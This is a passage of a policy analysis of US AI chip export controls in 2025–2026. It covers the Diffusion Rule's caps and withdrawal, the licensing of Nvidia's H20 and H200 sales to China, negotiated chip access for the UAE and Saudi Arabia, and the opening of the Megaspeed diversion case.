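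The limits on where trusted operators could build would have had little effect on the industry as a whole. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that over half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the favoured group. The burden would have fallen on the few middle-tier countries with large plans, above all Malaysia. SemiAnalysis expected Malaysia to have about 3.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it designed for advanced AI chips. The country cap would have allowed enough chips for about 305 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 chips in each. At up to 130 kilowatts a rack, these would have used some 40 megawatts, less than 3% of the capacity designed for AI. Trusted operators would have had to fill the rest. Malaysia therefore had the strongest grounds for complaint, but it also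 illustrated the concern behind the rule, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027.

### Who objected

Nvidia immediately criticised the rule as a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and a source at the company told The National (*US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*, 2025) that it would cover many gaming chips. That objection looks overstated, because the rule kept a licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The source also said the rule would make it harder for countries to build capacity for ordinary uses such as health care. This complaint is more convincing for a large national programme than for a single hospital.

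The cloud companies' interests differed. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably break the 7% limit. In *America Last?*, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) wrote that the industry shared the government's aim of beating China but objected to the means. Microsoft was better placed to qualify as a universal operator, but its president, Brad Smith, also asked for changes. GeekWire reported his complaint that the rule put important partners in a second tier, including Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Israel and India. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025), Smith also wrote that Beijing was using the rule to tell other governments they could not rely on the United States. If so, the rule had given a competitor a sales argument within six weeks. Smith's claim does not show that any buyer accepted the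 argument, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in changing the rule because it had data centres to fill in several of the countries he named.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Washington to reconsider the rule, warning that it "risks creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market", according to Turkel in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. The EU lets goods and companies move freely among its members, but 17 of those members were outside the favoured group, so a company could not always take its American chips from one member to another. The Baltic states and Poland were among Washington's firmest supporters over Ukraine, but CSIS suggests that countries were also judged unofficially on whether their own export enforcement was strong enough, a test that a loyal ally could fail.

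### The forecast of slow drift

In the CSIS paper, Barath Harithas makes the fullest argument that the rule would make customers lose trust in the United States. He expected that in the first years, middle-tier governments would still buy every chip the cap allowed and direct them to national priorities. Their data-centre owners would lease space to American cloud companies, because those companies could get chips. Meanwhile, richer governments would begin to fund alternatives of their own, less powerful than Nvidia's best but good enough for common work. They might build specialised chips for narrow industrial tasks, processors based on the open RISC-V design, and software based on open models, many of them Chinese. Harithas calls this a "Third Way" between Washington and Beijing.

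The rule pushed buyers in capped countries towards American cloud companies, whose software and support make leaving expensive. Harithas expects this lock-in to hold only while complying costs less than switching and the alternatives are poor. But a rented service is easier to cut off than chips a buyer owns, so the rule would have made some buyers more dependent on American companies and given them more reason to dislike that dependence.

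Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. It presents the cap as shrinking because the 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. But the cap was set in TPP, and the smaller number of new chips does the same amount of arithmetic. The country's share of a fast-growing world total would have shrunk, but not the cap itself. Harithas also says middle-tier countries would probably lack the computing power to train a model beyond 10²⁶ operations. Yet 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform that many in about two months. A government that put its whole allowance in one cluster could have reached the threshold, though it would have had little computing power left for anything else.

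China's response to the 2019 sanctions on Huawei may also be a poor guide to how middle-tier countries would respond to the rule. Harithas suggests that the rule might affect them as the sanctions affected China, which began a massive push for self-sufficiency that year. But China's plan for its own chip industry was already five years old by then, and Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden and was defending its policy, insisted that the controls had not sped it up. Most middle-tier countries had no comparable industry, and the rule still allowed them many chips.

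The four months before the withdrawal were hardly long enough to test the forecast. BIS began counting exports against the caps on 13 January, but nobody had to comply until May, and a serious chip programme takes years. The Baltic states' objection was only a statement, and it asked for better treatment inside the American system. That matches Harithas's prediction that governments would first try to climb into the top tier, but it does not establish that any of them had begun to leave. The small-order exception also made early hedging less likely, because the workloads that a worried buyer would move first, such as a payments system, are small enough that most would have needed no licence.

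Limited supply left buyers few alternatives to American chips. SemiAnalysis expected China to make 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies were on course to install 14.3 million accelerators, most of them faster than Huawei's, in the United States alone. In 2026 McGuire was still saying that the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips".

### Withdrawal and eighteen months of waiting

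The Trump administration used the critics' language when it dropped the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, promised a strategy of sharing American AI with trusted countries. BIS said it would publish a formal repeal and issue a replacement later. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS's promise of "a much simpler rule".

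Neither the replacement nor the formal repeal came soon. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on 23 July 2025 that the administration was still working on the replacement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A bipartisan group of senators wanted to keep the security requirements for overseas data centres, arguing that companies were eager to move AI infrastructure abroad in return for subsidies. Around the same time, The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule* cited a report that officials might abandon the replacement. The administration withdrew another planned replacement in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS did not formally repeal the old rule until November 2026, when it issued its rule on remote access.

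For 18 months, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations while officials ignored it. A buyer could get chips, but its only protection was an instruction not to enforce the requirement, which is much weaker than a repeal. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that existing shipments and data centres were carrying on more or less normally. Planning was harder, because a company choosing a country for its next data centre could not know whether Washington would restrict that country a month or a year later. Some companies held back investment for that reason, while others hurried to build before the rules changed again. Part of the more than $55 billion invested in Southeast Asia in 2025 may have come from this rush rather than from confidence.

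The withdrawal removed the caps and, with them, the public ranking that had offended governments such as those of the Baltic states. Anyone who wanted chips delivered in 2025 was better off than under the rule, but the gain is doubtful for a data centre due to open in 2028. BIS had offered a three-year roadmap and an "enduring" status for trusted operators, and both were gone within four months. A company that had replaced its Chinese networking equipment would have spent money to qualify for a status that BIS no longer offered. A ministry in Jakarta had no better way to predict this than specialists such as Harithas, who thought in February that the new administration would more likely than not embrace the rule and expand it.

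Frequent rule changes are therefore a second reason for doubt, separate from the fear of harsh rules. They may also slow the drift that Harithas predicted. A government that had launched a national chip programme in February 2025 because of the caps would have lost its main reason for it by May, so the next government to face a cap has some reason to wait before spending billions. When rules change often, buyers have more reason to choose cheap precautions they can undo, such as ordering early, signing shorter leases or testing a few workloads on other hardware.

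## Sales of the H20 and H200 to China

While the replacement for the Diffusion Rule stalled, the Trump administration set its chip policy towards China one product at a time. Between April 2025 and January 2026, it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, refused to allow sales of another chip, and approved the far more powerful H200 in return for a 25% payment. Meanwhile, the Chinese government told companies not to buy the chips that Washington had approved. Buyers in other countries could see from these decisions how firmly Washington held to a control it had justified on security grounds.

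### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 export limits. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. That is about 15% of the H100's TPP and just below the 2,400 threshold at which the rules cover chips of its density. But its fast memory makes it well suited to inference, which means running a trained model. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of Hopper-generation data-centre chips, which include the H20, to China (Nvidia, 2026).

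In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from approved Chinese sales, a payment that does not reduce the risk cited in April.

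The arrangement produced very little money. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in late August that the government had not published a regulation to put the 15% share into effect, according to Fortune (2025). She thought Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. By late October, licensed H20 sales had reached about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The government's share would be about $7.5 million.

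By then Beijing was doing most of the obstructing. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to monitor or control the chip. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or that anyone could switch them off remotely. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, but buyers cannot easily check a manufacturer's denial.

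In August Chinese regulators advised state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects to avoid the H20, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that production stopped and thousands of finished chips sat unused at Amkor, an American packaging company.

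### A stronger chip and a larger payment

Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. The administration refused in November 2025, but on 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD its MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory, and is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Eight months after stopping sales of a chip with a TPP of 2,368, the administration had approved one with a TPP of about 15,800.

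Unlike the 15% share, the new payment is an import tariff. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and the government collects 25% when they arrive. A tariff on imports is probably safer legally than a cut of sales abroad, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia (2026) said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so the payment came out of its own margin.

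BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the other terms on 15 January. It moved licence applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth that were already on sale in the United States. The exporter had to show that:

- the computing power it shipped to China would be no more than half of what it had shipped to American customers in the same product since launch;
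- the sale would not delay any American order or take factory capacity needed for American users;
- the buyer would screen its customers, keep out military users and disclose remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment.

BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter that uses that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

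The rule's supply guarantees cover only customers in the United States, so Nvidia could have put a Chinese order ahead of one from Munich without breaking them. China was also the only country under a US arms embargo to get the easier review, so a buyer in Lebanon still faced a presumption of denial for a chip that a company in Shanghai might get. BIS kept that presumption for Chinese companies' overseas data centres, which gave those companies a better chance of getting the chips at home than abroad. The presumption also still applied to shipments to China from outside the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes.

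### What reached China

Reuters reported in December that Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China by mid-February (*Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, Business Standard, 2025). The US government began granting licences that month, but Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to April 2026. In the following quarter, these shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia said the Chinese government was restricting sales and took a further charge of $0.4 billion for H200s it could not sell.

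Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its revenue. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that on 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. At the time, the company's China sales were under close scrutiny, its long-serving chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, and BIS had just announced its rule on remote access. Even customers with approval from both governments could no longer rely on Nvidia to supply them.

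The number of chips that arrived is harder to determine. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November 2026, cites people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten buyers. If all ten had received 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price CSIS used for the H100, the total would be $2.5 billion, close to Nvidia's figure for the quarter.

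The estimate of the Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion, more than four times the total licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported in 2026. Under the January rule, exporting 600,000 H200s would also require at least 1.2 million to have gone to American customers. Nvidia may not yet have recorded many of these chips as sold, traders may have bought them by other routes, or the estimate may be too high. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of licensed H200s, possibly about 100,000, had reached mainland users by November.

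### How much of the shift was Beijing's own policy

Nvidia's sales to China rose from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21.5% to 13% over the same period, but only because Nvidia was growing faster elsewhere. For the first two years of the controls, Chinese companies bought whatever Nvidia could still lawfully sell them. This changed in 2025, when Washington stopped H20 sales in April and Beijing began discouraging purchases in August.

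Estimates of the Chinese market since then differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) gives figures from the investment bank Bernstein, the research firm TrendForce and the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC. *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%* (莊, 2026) gives Bernstein's July 2026 estimate, which The Economist published first. In the last column, every figure except TrendForce's is what remains after subtracting Nvidia and AMD.

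| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guancha.cn, by units | 2025 | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| Bernstein, by value | 2025 | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | Not given |
| Bernstein, by value | 2026 | 8% | 50% | 80% |
| TrendForce forecast, high-end chips | 2026 | About 10% with AMD | Not given | Nearly 90% |

These estimates can't all describe the same market. The 40% share that Bernstein estimated for 2025 was worth about $8.2 billion. Divided among the 2.2 million Nvidia chips that Guancha.cn counted, that is only about $3,700 per chip, so the count probably includes many cheaper cards. The 34% share that IDC estimated for early 2026 cannot consist mainly of licensed H200s, because hardly any had arrived. Nvidia still had $12.4 billion in revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong in the six months to July 2026, although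 some of those goods may have gone to other countries. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero, which could be true only of the data-centre accelerators it sold officially.

Bernstein's forecasts give a rough way to separate the causes of Nvidia's decline in China. The bank put Nvidia's share of the market at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* reports that Bernstein's forecast for 2026 was 30–35% if the H200 could enter China and 8% if it could not. On those numbers, blocking the H200 lowered Nvidia's share by 22 to 27 percentage points, and the share would have fallen by 5 to 10 points anyway. Washington still limited the number of licences, but Nvidia could not sell even the amounts it was allowed, so Beijing was responsible for most of the 2026 loss.

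TrendForce's figures also suggest that policy pushed American chips out before Chinese ones could replace them. It expected shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by a little over 83% in 2026, and their share of the market to rise from 45% to nearly 90%. If the market was 100 units in 2025, Chinese suppliers' shipments would rise from 45 units to about 82, but the whole market would shrink to about 92 even as demand surged. In December 2025 TrendForce had expected a domestic share of only about 50%. It explained the new forecast by pointing to the Chinese government's encouragement of domestic chips and to improvements in manufacturing.

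Chinese companies evidently wanted to buy more from Nvidia. By the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US rules. Chinese regulators told some firms that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference.

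Chinese suppliers took advantage of the opening. Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei was short of chips because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Bernstein expects Chinese production to cover 39% of the country's demand in 2026 and to exceed demand in 2028, but the 2028 forecast depends on several years of very rapid growth.

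*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and self-reliance. The order of events makes the role of each clearer. China had wanted its own chip industry since 2014, but that policy alone did not stop its companies from tripling their purchases from Nvidia. US controls blocked sales of the best chips, and later the H20, which gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win on quality. Once Washington relented, Beijing chose to keep most of the American chips out. It might not have done so if Washington had never shown that it could stop the supply, so the controls are probably partly to blame for Nvidia's retreat in 2026 as well.

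### What other buyers could learn

Washington defended a control as essential in April and relaxed it for a payment in August, which makes the control look negotiable. Governments with money or minerals to offer may find that encouraging, since they could bargain for a licence. Smaller countries with little to offer have more reason to worry, because if Washington trades controls away, it may also impose them to gain something in a dispute.

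Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The administration could use this argument to defend the H200 sales, because by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and laboratory tests and checks on remote users are real security conditions. The argument is weaker for the H20, because the technology had barely changed between April and August 2025.

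*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a geopolitical prize to withhold or trade. Supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their industries around American policy, which was hard to do well while the White House was relaxing controls and Congress was trying to tighten them. The paper also argues that chips are a weaker chokepoint than Washington assumes, because smugglers evade the rules and developers learn to do more with less computing power. It therefore advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, and cites the growth of national AI programmes as a sign that they already are.

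The point about planning is persuasive, but the rest of the argument is weaker. If developers can increasingly manage with fewer or older chips, an interruption of American supply harms a buyer less, and the buyer has less reason to pay for an alternative. National AI programmes are also ambiguous evidence, because many of them buy American chips. Nvidia named sovereign customers as one source of growth in a part of its business whose revenue rose 138% in the year to July 2026. Chatham House gives no example of a government that changed its orders because of the H20 or H200.

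The usual reply is that flexible licensing keeps customers dependent, because selling China good but older chips would keep its programmers working with Nvidia's software and take revenue from Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said openly in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The growth in sales from 2022 to 2024 suggests that this can work on companies, but it did not work on the Chinese government, which had good reason to refuse once Washington had announced the purpose. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying in January 2026 that China was "rejecting" the H200. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, who also said that China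 had largely refused delivery.

Software dependence was weakening too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek optimised its V4 model of April 2026 for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD.

The dependence argument may hold better for third countries, most of which have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect. If Brazil told its companies to refuse Nvidia's chips, they would have few others to buy. Brazil could still take the Chinese case as a warning, because a change of policy in Washington stranded billions of dollars' worth of chips and a licence did not guarantee delivery. Nvidia's sales are unlikely to show how many governments took that warning, because the company could not meet demand in 2026.

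## Negotiated access for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia responded to uncertainty over American chips by moving closer to Washington. Both have money to invest, cheap energy for data centres and long-standing military ties with the United States. Since May 2025 they have used these advantages to negotiate for chips that most other licence countries can only apply for. The Emirates have made much more progress than Saudi Arabia, though their main AI company may lose its access in April 2027.

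### From licensing to a deal

BIS brought the Gulf under chip licensing in October 2023 using country lists it had drawn up for other purposes. Mondaq explains that the new licence area consisted of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, included the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. BIS said it would presume approval for such countries, but Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were slowing large shipments to the region while they reviewed the security risks. Microsoft later disclosed that licences from the Biden administration had still let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the Emirates. The A100 has about a third of the H100's TPP, so this equals about 6,800 H100s.

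American officials were particularly concerned about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the company promised to phase out the equipment and sold those investments. Giving up Chinese suppliers was one condition of G42's access to American chips even before any government-level deal existed.

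That deal came in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. The United States and the Emirates agreed on a framework that included a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The White House said the Emirates would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The Emirates had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

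Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If all 500,000 were GB300s, one year's imports would be 38 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for the whole country. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, said it would start with 18,000 GB300s and buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

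### Promises and approvals

| Date | Step | Size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reported plan for the Emirates | 500,000 chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42 |
| May 2025 | Humain's first planned purchase | 18,000 GB300s |
| September 2025 | New licences for Microsoft in the Emirates | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| July 2026 | Licence-free access for listed buyers in the Emirates | No number set |
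| October 2026 | Humain's new project with Nvidia | 84 megawatts |

Licences were slow to follow the May announcements. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved some sales to the Emirates after Abu Dhabi presented concrete plans for matching investment, but none to G42. The Commerce Department approved purchases by G42 and Humain on 19 November, subject to security and reporting requirements. A day earlier, the Saudi crown prince had told Trump at the White House that the kingdom would raise its investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. The timing suggests that investment mattered, although officials also needed those months to negotiate security terms.

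The November approvals were generous by the standards of the Diffusion Rule and small beside the promises. Each company's 35,000 chips came to about 2.7 times the old country cap. For G42, they were also about a third of its reported annual share. A rack of 72 chips from the previous generation uses up to 130 kilowatts, so at that rate 35,000 chips need

35,000 ÷ 72 × 130 kW ≈ 63 megawatts,

or about 6% of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

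Approved chips have also not necessarily been delivered. Microsoft's figure of 21,500 chips in place is firm, but it predates the deal. In late November 2026, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) still described the five-gigawatt campus as planned. It put the cost at more than $30 billion and listed OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners in the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. Humain's 84-megawatt project would hold roughly 46,000 chips at the same power per rack. The company wants more than six gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034, which would take about nine such projects a year.

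Construction, power and Nvidia's supply shortages can delay a data centre as much as licensing does, so Washington is not responsible for the whole gap between what was promised and what was delivered. Still, a buyer comparing these figures would be wise to plan around approvals and ignore the announced figures.

### A list of approved buyers in the Emirates

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences with an exemption for certain buyers in the Emirates. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the country from Group D:4 to Group A:5, the list of Washington's closest export-control partners. The move would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, which BIS was by then enforcing mainly for countries in the D groups. But BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates and exempted only shipments whose recipient and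 end users were all on an approved list.

The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It does not cover state-owned companies, so the national oil company would need a licence to buy its own cluster. A private bank would also need one. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has been promised favourable review but is not exempt. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

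G42 and Core42 have a weaker position than the others. Their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and BIS said they would have to apply to keep it if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control specialists said they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously. The condition might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with the requirements.

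The condition is hard to explain as a security measure. BIS already lets G42 receive the most powerful chips, and if it doubted the company's safeguards, it could demand better ones. Ownership does matter for some risks, because an American parent is easier to prosecute and less likely to follow orders from Abu Dhabi, but BIS did not give this explanation. The eight American companies also have a separate exemption that lets them import equipment such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres. BIS did not give G42 this exemption, so the company may need a licence for the cameras even though it can receive the chips without one.

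Law firms describe the Emirates' position under the November 2026 rule differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a new licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, alongside the requirement for five other countries. Morrison Foerster and BIS's own summary list only the five. The July rule probably explains the difference, because it had tied the Emirates' licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which BIS repealed in November. To keep the Emirates under licensing, BIS would have had to name them in the replacement rule. On that reading, the clause is new, as Holland & Knight reports, but it only preserves a requirement Emirati buyers had faced since July.

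Saudi Arabia has no such list. Its companies still need licences because the kingdom remains in Group D:4, but Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf countries. Four days after that rule took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule, so governments that wanted better terms would have to negotiate their own.

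### Offers to a wider group

The American AI Exports Program is one of two American programmes that offer other countries a closer relationship. President Trump set it up by executive order on 23 July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications for a foreign market. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but Morgan Lewis points out that they must still comply with export controls and end-user policies. A foreign buyer may therefore get cheaper finance and an official sponsor, but no promise that BIS will approve the next shipment.

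Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is an agreement among partner governments to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore, and the Emirates joined in January 2026. Members commit to protecting sensitive technology and reducing risky dependence on single suppliers, and in return they take part in joint projects and investment. In November 2026 the Emirates and eight other American partners pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology, The National reports. The partners made that pledge to Washington, but buyers worried about interruption need a commitment from Washington.

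Membership of Pax Silica has not protected signatories from new controls. Singapore had been a member for eleven months when BIS included it among the five countries in the November rule. The same rule treats Israeli chip designers less favourably than designers from most other close partners. Those that BIS has not already approved cannot qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expects them to face immediate disruption. Pax Silica may still give members a better hearing when they complain, but so far it seems to be a forum for cooperation that does not guarantee supply.

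### Secure access or political favour

The Emirates' experience can be read as proof that a country outside the closest circle of allies can secure access. In under three years, the country went from slow case-by-case licensing to exemptions with no expiry date for its government and the eight American companies. BIS also has an export control officer in the Emirates, and Morgan Lewis describes Emirati companies that developed their own systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. A government that wants the same treatment can at least see some of what it would have to build.

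The decision can also be read as proof that access depends on payment and political favour, and BIS's own reasons support this reading. The Federal Register notice begins with cooperation against Iran and credits the Emirates with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It then cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States before discussing the country's export controls. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, presents the chips as a reward for that help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision to the Emirates' growing part in Washington's Iran strategy and to revenue for American companies.

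Saudi Arabia pledged investment on a similar scale and got the same number of chips for its national company in November 2025, but it got no exemption in 2026, so money alone does not explain the Emirates' better terms. The Emirates' part in the war may also have mattered, as may better export controls or the longer record of G42 and Microsoft in meeting American conditions. Two countries are too few to show how much each factor counted. However, the second reading fits G42's deadline much better, because a company that has met its security conditions can still lose its exemption for being Emirati.

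The Gulf governments found an alternative to changing suppliers. In the earlier switching rule, p is the chance that politics interrupts American supply, and the Emirates used money and political effort to lower it. For a rich country this can be cheaper than it looks, because investments in American data centres may earn a return, whereas the extra cost of inferior chips is lost. A large investor also has some influence in Washington. But its American assets are exposed to US decisions, so in a serious quarrel the Emirates could now lose both their chip supply and part of their savings.

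Emirati behaviour suggests that the government considers the remaining risk acceptable. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership. According to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ADNOC will use an OpenAI platform to coordinate oil production, field planning and sales, with its own experts in charge of key decisions. A buyer worried about American suppliers would move such sensitive work away from them first, but ADNOC plans to use one for it, though it has so far only announced the plan. ADNOC also has its own AI system for energy work, which might limit the disruption if access were interrupted.

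The chip agreement does not constrain other American policies. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. Such a tax could fall on the companies that BIS had exempted from licensing in July, and on the four fifths of Emirati chips reportedly meant for American operators. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that American unpredictability was a risk but also an opportunity for the Emirates, as companies look for more stable places to keep their data and services. That may be true of data storage, but it is less convincing for AI, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi with Nvidia chips is subject to the same export rules wherever its customers come from.

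Few other buyers could secure access the way the Emirates did. Egypt, where Huawei is competing for business, cannot offer a trillion dollars of investment, and a hospital group in Brazil can offer only its own purchases. These buyers can improve their security and export enforcement, but they cannot know whether those measures would have won the Emirates access without the investment and the war.

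## The Megaspeed case and chips that report their location

Export controls would do the least harm to buyers without the Emirates' bargaining power if Washington acted only against companies that divert chips to unauthorised buyers or countries. BIS can put such a company on the Entity List and check whether particular chips are still where the exporter said they would go. If these two tools worked well, a buyer such as a hospital group in Brazil would hardly notice the controls. The best public test of these tools so far is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

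### Megaspeed from 2024 to 2026

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. It rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of it to Chinese customers. Bloomberg found that the company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, more than any other buyer in the region, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

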